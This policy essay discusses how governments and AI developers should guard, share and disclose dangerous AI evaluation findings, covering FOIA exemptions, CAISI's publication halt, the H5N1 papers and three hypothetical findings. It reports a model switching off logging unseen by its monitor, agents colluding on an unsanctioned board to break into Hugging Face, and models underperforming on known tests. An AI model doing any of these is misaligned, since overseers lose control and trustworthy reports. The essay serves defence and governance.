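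### Signs of a leak

In at least two of the six cases, someone could have caught the leak earlier. GitGuardian, the company whose researcher found the CISA repository, had tried to contact the account's owner seven times in the previous two months, according to The Stack. Teixeira's supervisors had seen him reading material he didn't need. Useful warning signs inside an agency are a reader who opens many unrelated findings, large downloads, logins at strange hours, and someone switching off a protection that everyone else leaves on. Each usually has an innocent explanation, so a person who knows the reader's job should review the activity before anyone makes an accusation.

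An agency can also plant decoys to detect snooping. It might put a fake password in the annex that unlocks nothing and sends an alert when anyone tries it. An invented file with a tempting title can send an alert when opened, because nobody with a legitimate task would open it.

The developer may notice a leak before the agency does. If users suddenly start entering prompts very close to the secret jailbreak, or to a question from an unpublished test, the wording may have leaked, or the similarity may be a coincidence, since other people look for jailbreaks too. To help tell the two apart, the developer can include an odd, harmless phrase in the copy it gives the agency. If that phrase appears in a stranger's prompt, a coincidence is very unlikely. Using a different phrase for each recipient would also show whose copy leaked.

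An agency often first learns for certain of a leak when a journalist calls. By then it may also have to deal with forgeries, as the European Medicines Agency did. If it announces which of the circulating pages are fake, it implies that the rest are real. It would do better to describe the finding accurately in its own words, at the level of detail it had already cleared for the summary, and to comment on an individual page only if the page is forged and could get somebody hurt.

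## What the public, legislators and outside scientists may see

A finding can become public without a breach, because anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In 2026, however, the US government released so little about its AI tests that most complaints were about too much secrecy.

### What freedom-of-information law protects

FOIA has nine exemptions. Even when one applies, the agency must release any part of the record that it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. Congress wrote none of the exemptions for AI findings, but California has one specifically for reports under SB 53.

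Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and courts seldom overrule officials who describe a danger to national security. The exemption doesn't cover ordinary CAISI tests, which are unclassified. But officials may classify a record even after someone has requested it, if the record meets the usual conditions for classification, the government hasn't officially released it, and a senior official directs or takes part in the decision. So CAISI could still protect a dangerous transcript if its staff recognized the danger in time.

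Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the laws that courts have accepted. One of them governs cooperative research and development agreements, under which a federal laboratory and a company do research together. The laboratory must protect confidential business information it receives from the company. It may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have been confidential business information had the company supplied them.

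This law would suit many CAISI tests, but the testing agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers them. Five years of secrecy is long enough for most software flaws but too short for a method of making a pathogen.

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Many courts used to apply it only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court did not decide whether information can qualify without that promise.

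Most of a developer's report to CAISI should meet that test, especially if the developer has a written promise. But some parts of the report may not be commercial. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial just because its release could hurt a company's business. The failure rate in the invented autonomy finding might therefore lack protection.

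CAISI's own results are harder to protect under Exemption 4 because the agency produced them. The exemption would cover passages that reveal what the company supplied, such as details of the model's design, but perhaps not a transcript of CAISI's questions and the model's answers.

FOIA also has no general exemption for dangerous information. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy refused to release maps showing how far an explosion at a base in Washington State could reach. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on covers only personnel matters. It said the government could turn to other exemptions, including the one for classified information, or to Congress. An unclassified CAISI transcript about growing a pathogen could be dangerous to release and still not qualify for an exemption.

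| Record | Most likely protection | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's confidential report to CAISI | Exemption 4 | Whether every part is commercial |
| Results of a test under a cooperative research agreement | Exemption 3, for up to five years | Whether CAISI's agreements are of this kind |
| Results of CAISI's own test without such an agreement | Exemption 1, if officials classify them | No exemption for danger alone |
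| A software flaw that a company shares under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exemption 3 | Whether the company followed the act's procedures, and whether the act is still in force |
| Results of an NSA test | Exemptions 1 and 3 | Little, because a 1959 law also protects the NSA's activities |

A developer can close much of the gap in protection from disclosure before testing starts by asking for a cooperative research agreement, getting a written promise of confidentiality, and marking the passages it considers confidential. Agencies must normally notify a company before they release information it has marked, which gives the company time to object or sue.

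### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish many of its assessments voluntarily. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put Executive Order 14409 into effect. The instruction came amid worry that models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government.

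Objections came from both parties. In a letter of June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that CAISI's earlier reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The institutes had no American company's secrets to protect, and they had good reason to warn people quickly because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model. In an August letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that CAISI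 no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He asked the Commerce Department to justify the wider halt (Khanna, 2026).

By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but no permanent director. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the center's findings, while supporters think the connection could bring it influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

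### A framework that only companies may read

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing models by the August 1 deadline. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmarks but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Officials went over the AI framework with companies, including Nvidia. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Allied governments could not tell whether they would qualify as "trusted partners" with early access to models.

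Legislators were asking for the same information. In an August 3 letter released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators gave the administration 30 days to explain how it decides to restrict a model, under what law, and how a company can challenge the decision. They also asked whether outside experts could take part in the benchmarking. They wanted an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. The five included Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, whom officials would normally brief early on a secret program.

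On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied that it would need more than 20 working days. On September 1 the group sued ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

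The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, ONCD withheld all 30 records the agencies had found, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release.

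ONCD also supplied an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government offered a seven-page draft executive order from May as the record on its legal authority. The remaining 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

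### How strong the government's reasons are

ONCD has its strongest case for withholding the messages about trusted partners. It says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which companies usually keep private, so Exemption 4 probably covers most of the names. Hackers could also use a public list to learn which organizations can use an unusually powerful hacking tool. But officials chose or approved these partners, and they could describe that process without naming any customers.

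The case for withholding the framework looks weaker. ONCD cited Exemption 1, although an official had called the framework unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, or the August remark may have been careless. If the framework was already classified when officials reviewed it with companies on August 4, everyone who saw it there needed a clearance. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't quite match the standard for any of the three classification levels.

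ONCD also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects technical information about threats and defenses that companies share with the government. A set of rules written by the government doesn't obviously qualify. ONCD's third ground, Exemption 5, protects drafts, legal advice and the president's consultations, so it suits the draft executive order. Courts are more skeptical when an agency uses it for a finished policy or for a document that officials have shown to outsiders.

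A judge could still accept any of these grounds, and Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November. There is also no public sign that the administration has answered the five senators or given Congress the framework, though the intelligence committees may have had private briefings. FOIA doesn't let agencies withhold anything from Congress, but in practice courts treat an individual member's request like anyone else's, so a member without a committee's backing has little leverage.

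### The argument for secrecy

A published test is easier to beat. Tech Policy Press, although critical of the executive order, accepts that classifying the benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them to avoid the review. Companies may share more if they expect the results to stay private, since they don't have to worry about how each one will look to investors.

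Secrecy can also protect against documents that are harmless separately but could do harm when combined. Intelligence lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. US classification rules recognize it by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the usual standard for classification.

Suppose CAISI published every model's score on a cyber test but kept the threshold for restricting a model secret. If the government restricted a model that scored 73 but not one that scored 64, readers would know that the threshold probably lies between those scores. Although no single report would reveal the threshold, each new score could narrow the range, and a developer could eventually aim just below it.

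AI makes such combinations much easier to find. On July 30, 2026, the Pentagon took down 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its weapons-testing office out of concern that AI could turn them into secret intelligence, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security* (2026), a summary of Federal News Network reporting. Comparing 25 reports in pairs means checking 300 combinations, which is tedious for a person but easy for a model.

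The concern is reasonable, but foreign intelligence services have had years to copy those reports. Taking them down therefore mostly inconveniences people who hadn't saved them, such as congressional staff, contractors and independent analysts. Critics pointed out that the Pentagon had also recently cut its oversight staff.

The mosaic theory also has no natural limit, because almost any document could reveal something sensitive when combined with another. Officials who rely on it should have to describe the combination they fear, at least to a judge in private. They could then look for a narrower remedy than full secrecy. In the cyber scores example, CAISI could publish broad ranges instead of exact numbers, or wait until the threshold had changed.

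### The argument against secrecy

Secrecy keeps outsiders from catching mistakes. Protect Democracy's main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what went wrong. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

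Other developers could use those reports to look for the same failure in their own systems. But they can't know whether the government's framework tests for it, or whether their fixes conflict with federal requirements they haven't seen. The example has limits, because OpenAI could describe an attack that was already over, whereas a finding about an unreleased model may concern a danger nobody has fixed. It still shows that developers can publish a great deal about an autonomy failure within weeks.

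Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to detect. Early access to a powerful model, as with Project Glasswing, is a commercial advantage, but small companies and open-source programmers have no visible way to apply for it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has a history of using its regulatory power to play companies off against each other. Allen writes for the plaintiff, and nothing released so far shows that officials chose trusted partners improperly. But unless the criteria are public, officials can't prove that they chose fairly, even if they did.

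People who have to prepare for a danger may also lack the information they need. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) counts investors, independent evaluators, and California legislators voting on AI standards among them. Congress had a similar problem in deciding whether to extend the liability protections that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on. The protections were due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them, but the administration hadn't published the terms on which companies take part.

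These objections are strongest against keeping procedures secret, and procedures are mostly what the administration's critics ask to see. Knowing how long a company has to appeal, or which agency selects trusted partners, would not help anyone attack a water plant.

Deciding what outside scientists may see is harder, because they sometimes need the dangerous details to check a result or build a defense. Biologists and governments faced that problem in 2011.

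### The dispute over the H5N1 experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011 two research teams, both with US government funding, made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted to *Nature*.

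The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. That December, officials announced that the board had unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The board had never recommended this before. Its advice was not binding, and officials had little power to impose it because of limits on classifying basic research.

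The journals were willing to consider removing details from the papers if the government found a way to give the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them, but nobody managed to set up such a system. Someone would have had to decide which of the many flu laboratories around the world qualified, store the details, and stop recipients from passing them on. Export law made this harder, because restricting the papers could have triggered license requirements that full publication would have avoided. A government copy might also have been subject to a FOIA request. Many people already knew some of the results, because Fouchier had described them at a conference in Malta in September.

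In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended largely by flu experts, favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In late March the biosecurity board met again to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

By then, Fouchier's revised paper had made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, which made the virus seem less dangerous than early reports had suggested. The board had also heard new evidence that the mutations could help health officials recognize worrying strains in the wild. It also knew that selective sharing wasn't available, so it had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from nearly everyone.

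Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had favored speakers who wanted publication. Critics also doubted that many countries could sequence viruses fast enough for the mutations to be useful as a warning. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export license before sending the final paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

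There is no public evidence that anyone has used either paper to cause harm. This only weakly supports publishing, because the details remain available and a rare misuse might not have happened yet. The attempt at selective sharing is more useful evidence. It failed partly because officials began designing it after the papers were with the journals. They tried to arrange the recipient list, secure storage and clear legal authority it required in about three months, during an international argument.

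A government that expects dangerous AI findings can start preparing before it receives them. The biology finding would need a few dozen readers in health agencies and DNA synthesis companies, far fewer than the flu papers needed, and the receiving agency could vet those readers now. The agency could also get export licenses for foreign readers and ask Congress for a narrow FOIA exemption covering methods that would help someone make a weapon.

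Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish their work and be recognized for it, so the board's job was to judge whether to hold them back. An AI developer, by contrast, may be glad to keep an embarrassing result secret, so a panel that reviews AI findings needs the power to recommend more disclosure as well as less.

### Publishing part of a finding

The European Commission's code already requires signatories to publish a summary of their safety framework and of each Model Report if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the test results and the safeguards. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already covered.

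A company's public summary gives outsiders something to question, but the company decides what is necessary and what to remove. The AI Office has the full report, so it could compare the two and state publicly whether the summary is fair. That would take little time and reveal no hazardous detail. CAISI could do the same for American developers, many of which already publish long reports on their models.

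Delayed release works well for jailbreaks and software flaws, which become less dangerous once fixed. When CAISI makes a finding, it should set the date or event that will trigger its release, because officials who must decide again every month will usually find a reason to wait.

Legislators can see much more than the public. Members of Congress don't need a clearance because their office entitles them to see classified information, but their staff do. In the most sensitive cases, the administration may brief only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both chambers and of the two intelligence committees. Briefing only eight people makes a leak less likely, but they usually have no technical staff in the room and can't discuss what they learn with colleagues who write AI laws. Briefing the full committees together with two or three cleared specialists would be better.

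The five senators' format, an unclassified answer with a classified annex, would also suit regular reports. The public part could give the number of models tested, how many exceeded the threshold, what kinds of danger the testers found and how long the reviews took. The annex could name the models. Executive Order 14409 doesn't require such a summary and, as Tech Policy Press notes, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. But the office can start an audit under its own legal powers, so a committee could ask it to check whether officials apply the framework consistently.

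A standing panel of outside scientists with clearances could read the full finding, which the public can't, and publish its conclusion, its vote and a short dissent. The public learned from the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper that the experts seriously disagreed, which a bland official statement would have hidden. Members should serve fixed terms so that officials can't remove someone for an unwelcome vote. The panel should include people who don't depend on AI companies or the testing agencies for money. It would also need publication rights like those the best agreements give assessors working inside AI companies.

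When an agency withholds a finding entirely, it can still publish a notice explaining why. FOIA lawsuits already produce a basic version, the Vaughn index, named after a 1973 case in which a court required the government to itemize what it was withholding and justify each item. Protect Democracy had to sue to get ONCD's index, which revealed that the testing framework is only seven pages long and that the records on its legal authority consist of one draft.

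An agency should publish such a notice within a few weeks of receiving a finding, without waiting for a lawsuit. For the biology finding, the notice might state that the agency has a result about laboratory assistance from an unreleased model, that it is withholding the method because it could help someone make a weapon, that a named panel agreed, and that the agency will review the decision in a year. The notice should omit the developer's name if thieves could use it to work out where to look. Sometimes even the existence of a finding is sensitive, as when operators haven't yet been told to replace flawed encryption. The agency could then postpone the notice until the operators are warned, but it should give the congressional committees the full explanation at once.

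## Three findings taken through the three regimes

Classification, vulnerability disclosure and export control can all apply to the same finding, and they can conflict over who may read it.

| | Classification | Vulnerability disclosure | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government official with classification authority | The finder and whoever can fix the flaw | The developer at first, then a licensing agency |
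| Who may read | Cleared people who need to know | People who can help with the repair | US citizens and permanent residents, plus foreign people whom a license or exception covers |
| What triggers protection | An official expects damage to national security, and the government owns, produced or controls the information | A finder reports a flaw privately | The information is needed to make or use a listed item, or the recipient or use is restricted |
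| How long it lasts | Ten years by default, and up to 25 or longer for some weapons information | Often 45 or 90 days, or longer by agreement | As long as the information stays unpublished and controlled |
| How it treats foreigners | Normally excludes them, though allied governments can receive secrets under agreements | Makes no distinction by nationality | May require a license, depending on citizenship |
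| Penalty | Loss of a clearance or job, and prison for serious leaks | Usually only lost trust, unless someone signed a contract | Fines, and up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| How secrecy ends | A set date or event, or an official's decision | The fix is ready or the embargo runs out | Publication, or a change in the rules |

None of these regimes obliges anyone to act on a danger. Under the classification rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official who knowingly, willfully or negligently classifies something improperly can face the same workplace sanctions as one who leaks a secret. That should discourage officials from marking a whole report Secret just to be safe, although few people outside the agency could tell if they did.

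A developer can usually avoid conflicts by applying different regimes to different parts of a finding. The cyber finding is the easiest of the three invented cases because somebody can fix the flaw.

### The flaw in the water controller

Suppose the controller's manufacturer is German, does not sell it in China, and can produce a fix in 60 days.

In the first 24 hours, the developer should call the manufacturer's security team and tell CISA that it has done so. Only the manufacturer can write the fix, so any delay in reaching it leaves plants exposed for longer. Export law allows the call even if the manufacturer is foreign, because BIS exempts this kind of report. Officials generally can't classify the flaw, since the developer found it with its own staff and tests. A cautious developer's most likely mistake is to tell an intelligence agency first and wait for advice. That would lose time,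 and the agency might prefer that the flaw stay open.

The developer also has to restrict the model that day, because anyone with access to it could ask it to find the same flaw again. A filter that refused questions about only this controller would reveal which controller has the flaw, so the filter should cover attacks on all industrial controllers. Anthropic and OpenAI took a similarly broad approach in December. They are strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

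During the first month, the developer and the manufacturer should agree on when the embargo ends. They could publish the technical details once 90 percent of plants have installed the fix or after a year, whichever comes first. CISA should warn plants before the fix is ready. It can tell them to disconnect the controller from the internet and limit remote logins, which reveals little about the flaw. Foreign plants can receive the warning too, because BIS does not apply its cybersecurity controls to a message that merely identifies a product believed to have a flaw.

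Officials could easily spoil this step by putting the warning in a classified report. Executive Order 13526 lets agencies pass classified information to private operators of critical infrastructure, but the reader still needs a clearance, and a small-town water utility probably employs nobody who has one. If the NSA knows which foreign group is likely to attack the plants, it can put that in a classified addendum. The order requires officials to use an addendum whenever practicable when only a small part of a document is classified. CISA and the manufacturer should also agree on the wording of the public warning, to avoid the kind of confusion Caputo and colleagues described after the encryption announcements.

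The manufacturer releases the fix on day 60, and plants install it over the rest of the first year. The plants that serve the most people should go first, as Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their critical systems to new encryption before their other systems. Small utilities may need help, and Executive Order 14409 directs CISA to make it easier for local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

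Suppose 90 percent of plants have the fix by the tenth month. The embargo has then worked, because most plants fixed the error before attackers could read about it. The developer should now publish the details so that other manufacturers can check their own products for the same error. It should not extend the embargo for the remaining plants, because some of them may never install the fix. CISA can contact those plants directly before publication.

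Vulnerability disclosure should therefore govern most of this case. Classification is useful only for the government's own intelligence about attackers, and export control mainly for deciding who may receive tools that deliver the exploit. If attackers were already using the flaw, however, the manufacturer would have 24 hours to file an early warning under EU law, and CISA would have to publish protective steps within days, even if those steps helped other attackers find the flaw.

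### The amateurs who matched specialists

The biology finding starts with a similar call but has no equivalent of the manufacturer's fix. In the first 24 hours, the developer should limit access to the version of the model without safeguards to the few employees who need it, and send a one-page summary to CAISI, whose testing agreements, unlike Executive Order 14409, cover biology. The summary should state that the model helps amateurs rescue failed experiments, that one jailbreak still works, and when the company plans to release the model.

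On the first day officials only have to decide whom to involve, and they don't need the transcripts for that. A worried employee may want to attach them to prove that the danger is real, but the developer can't take back a transcript once it has emailed it.

The developer can treat the jailbreak as a software flaw, repair it, and privately warn other companies whose models might have the same weakness. In the first month, the developer could easily make the mistake of closing the case once the repair works, even though the model still has the dangerous capability.

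Officials should spend the month choosing which defenses to set up outside the company. A few dozen people at health agencies and DNA synthesis companies need to know which kinds of laboratory work the model helped with most. Two or three government biologists should read the full transcripts at the developer's office. If officials compare the result with secret intelligence about groups that want biological weapons, they can classify that comparison and leave the rest of their analysis unclassified.

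The developer should have checked export rules before the trial, because any foreign employee who ran it has already read the transcripts. The developer also has to identify the few transcripts that may need a license before inviting a foreign specialist to read them.

CAISI should also find out whether other models can give the same help. It has already helped build a similar comparison in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale AI developed it with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. They usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous.

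Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. A biology version would let CAISI screen many models quickly, but it would measure knowledge more than practical help. CAISI would still have to test the highest-scoring models in a trial with volunteers.

By the end of the first year, the developer may have released the model with stronger safeguards, but the transcripts are as dangerous as on the first day. Even classification might not last long enough, because the order reserves the longest periods for narrow categories such as "key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction". A technique for rescuing a failed experiment might not qualify. The developer's own transcripts normally aren't classified, so their protection depends on contracts and how careful the company is.

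Neglect is probably the greatest danger in that year. The testers leave, another company buys the developer, and the transcripts end up in an archive that thousands of employees can search. Export law covers what Americans do anywhere in the world in connection with the spread of biological weapons, but it does not require a company to clean up its archive. The developer should name one person responsible for the transcripts, keep a single encrypted copy, and require any buyer to accept the same restrictions. Once a year, that person and CAISI should remove readers who no longer need access and decide whether the overall result can become public.

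The developer should keep the details and promise the government in writing how it will protect them. Officials should classify only what reveals their own intelligence, and the developer should get export licenses early for the foreign experts it needs. If a freely downloadable model had the same ability, the government should instead publish a warning at once and keep only the laboratory details secret.

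### The six runs that switched off logging

The autonomy finding is the least useful to an attacker, but it creates the most urgent work for the developer on its own systems, because the monitor that missed all six failures also watches the AI agents working inside the company. In the first 24 hours, the developer should limit what those agents can do and send their logs to a machine they can't reach. It should also save the full records of the six runs and the exact version of the model that produced them.

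Engineers will probably want to retrain the model immediately. Retraining could stop it from touching the logs without removing whatever led it to do so, and if the engineers kept only the new version, investigators could no longer study the old one. That same day, the lawyers have to work out whether the failure counts as an incident under state law and when any report is due.

Engineers at other developers most need the result, because their monitors may have the same blind spot. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues) treats both AI companies and governments as best placed to manage an initial response. Within the first week, the developer should send other companies' security teams a short description of what the monitor missed. It can later show the transcripts to named people who need them to test a fix.

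In the first month, the developer should send its own warning to its competitors before it asks an agency for help. Officials who receive the report have to protect it, and they may reasonably decide that they can't pass it to those competitors. If the NSA analyzed the six runs and classified its analysis, most of the engineers who could use the analysis, many of them foreign citizens, could not read it.

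Export rules are less restrictive, but they affect what the developer's warning should say and who should receive it. The transcripts probably need no license for most countries. A detailed explanation of how to get past a monitor is riskier because it could count as controlled know-how about intrusion software. The exemption for reporting flaws can still apply if the recipient is a system administrator, security team or software developer responsible for the repair, but not if the purpose is general research. The developer should therefore send the warning to the team that runs a similar monitor, even at a company in London or Paris, and not to a mailing list for safety researchers.

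Existing reporting laws do little to get warnings to these teams. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that the current rules do not reliably lead to independent investigations or industry-wide safety improvements. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but the EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

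The companies may soon have their own channel. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working on safety problems with its two main competitors. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could pass on a warning about a monitor within hours. But smaller developers, including non-members, need the warning too, and a body run by the largest companies may be slow to press one of them to admit an embarrassing failure.

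Over the first year, the developer has to repair the monitor, retrain the model and show that both changes worked. It could easily declare success too early. The model failed in 3 percent of the original runs. If it still failed at that rate, 50 new runs would have about a 22 percent chance of showing no failures (0.97<sup>50</sup>). Repeating all 200 runs would cut that chance to about 0.2 percent. These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the model doesn't behave better because it recognizes the test.

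About 90 days after warning the other companies, the developer should publish the failure rate, the repair and the kind of behavior the monitor missed. Researchers could then look for the same problem in models the developer has never seen. The full transcripts can stay private until companies have replaced similar monitors.

This case therefore calls for a short embargo among developers, no classification of the developer's own result, and as little export licensing as the law allows. If the model had switched off the logging through an unknown flaw in widely used software, the developer would have to tell the software's maker first and leave the flaw out of its warning to other companies until a fix was ready.

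### Ten questions to ask about any finding

An inspector or a legislator's aide could ask most of these questions without seeing any dangerous details.

1. Did the first report reach someone with the power to act within a day?
2. For each item in the report, can someone name the decision it informs?
3. Did the developer restrict the model as well as the file? A thief doesn't need the report if the model will produce the same answer again.
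4. Does everyone on the reader list have a current task that requires the finding, and when did anyone last remove a name?
5. Did someone check export rules before foreign colleagues saw the material, and get licenses for the experts who needed them?
6. Do the people who have to build the defense know enough to build it, including those without clearances?
7. If officials classified anything, did they limit it to the parts that met the legal test?
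8. Has anyone tested whether other available models can do the same thing?
9. Does every secret item have a review date, and a named person who will still be responsible for it after the original testers leave?
10. If the finding leaked tonight, would each holder know whom to call, and what to switch off first?
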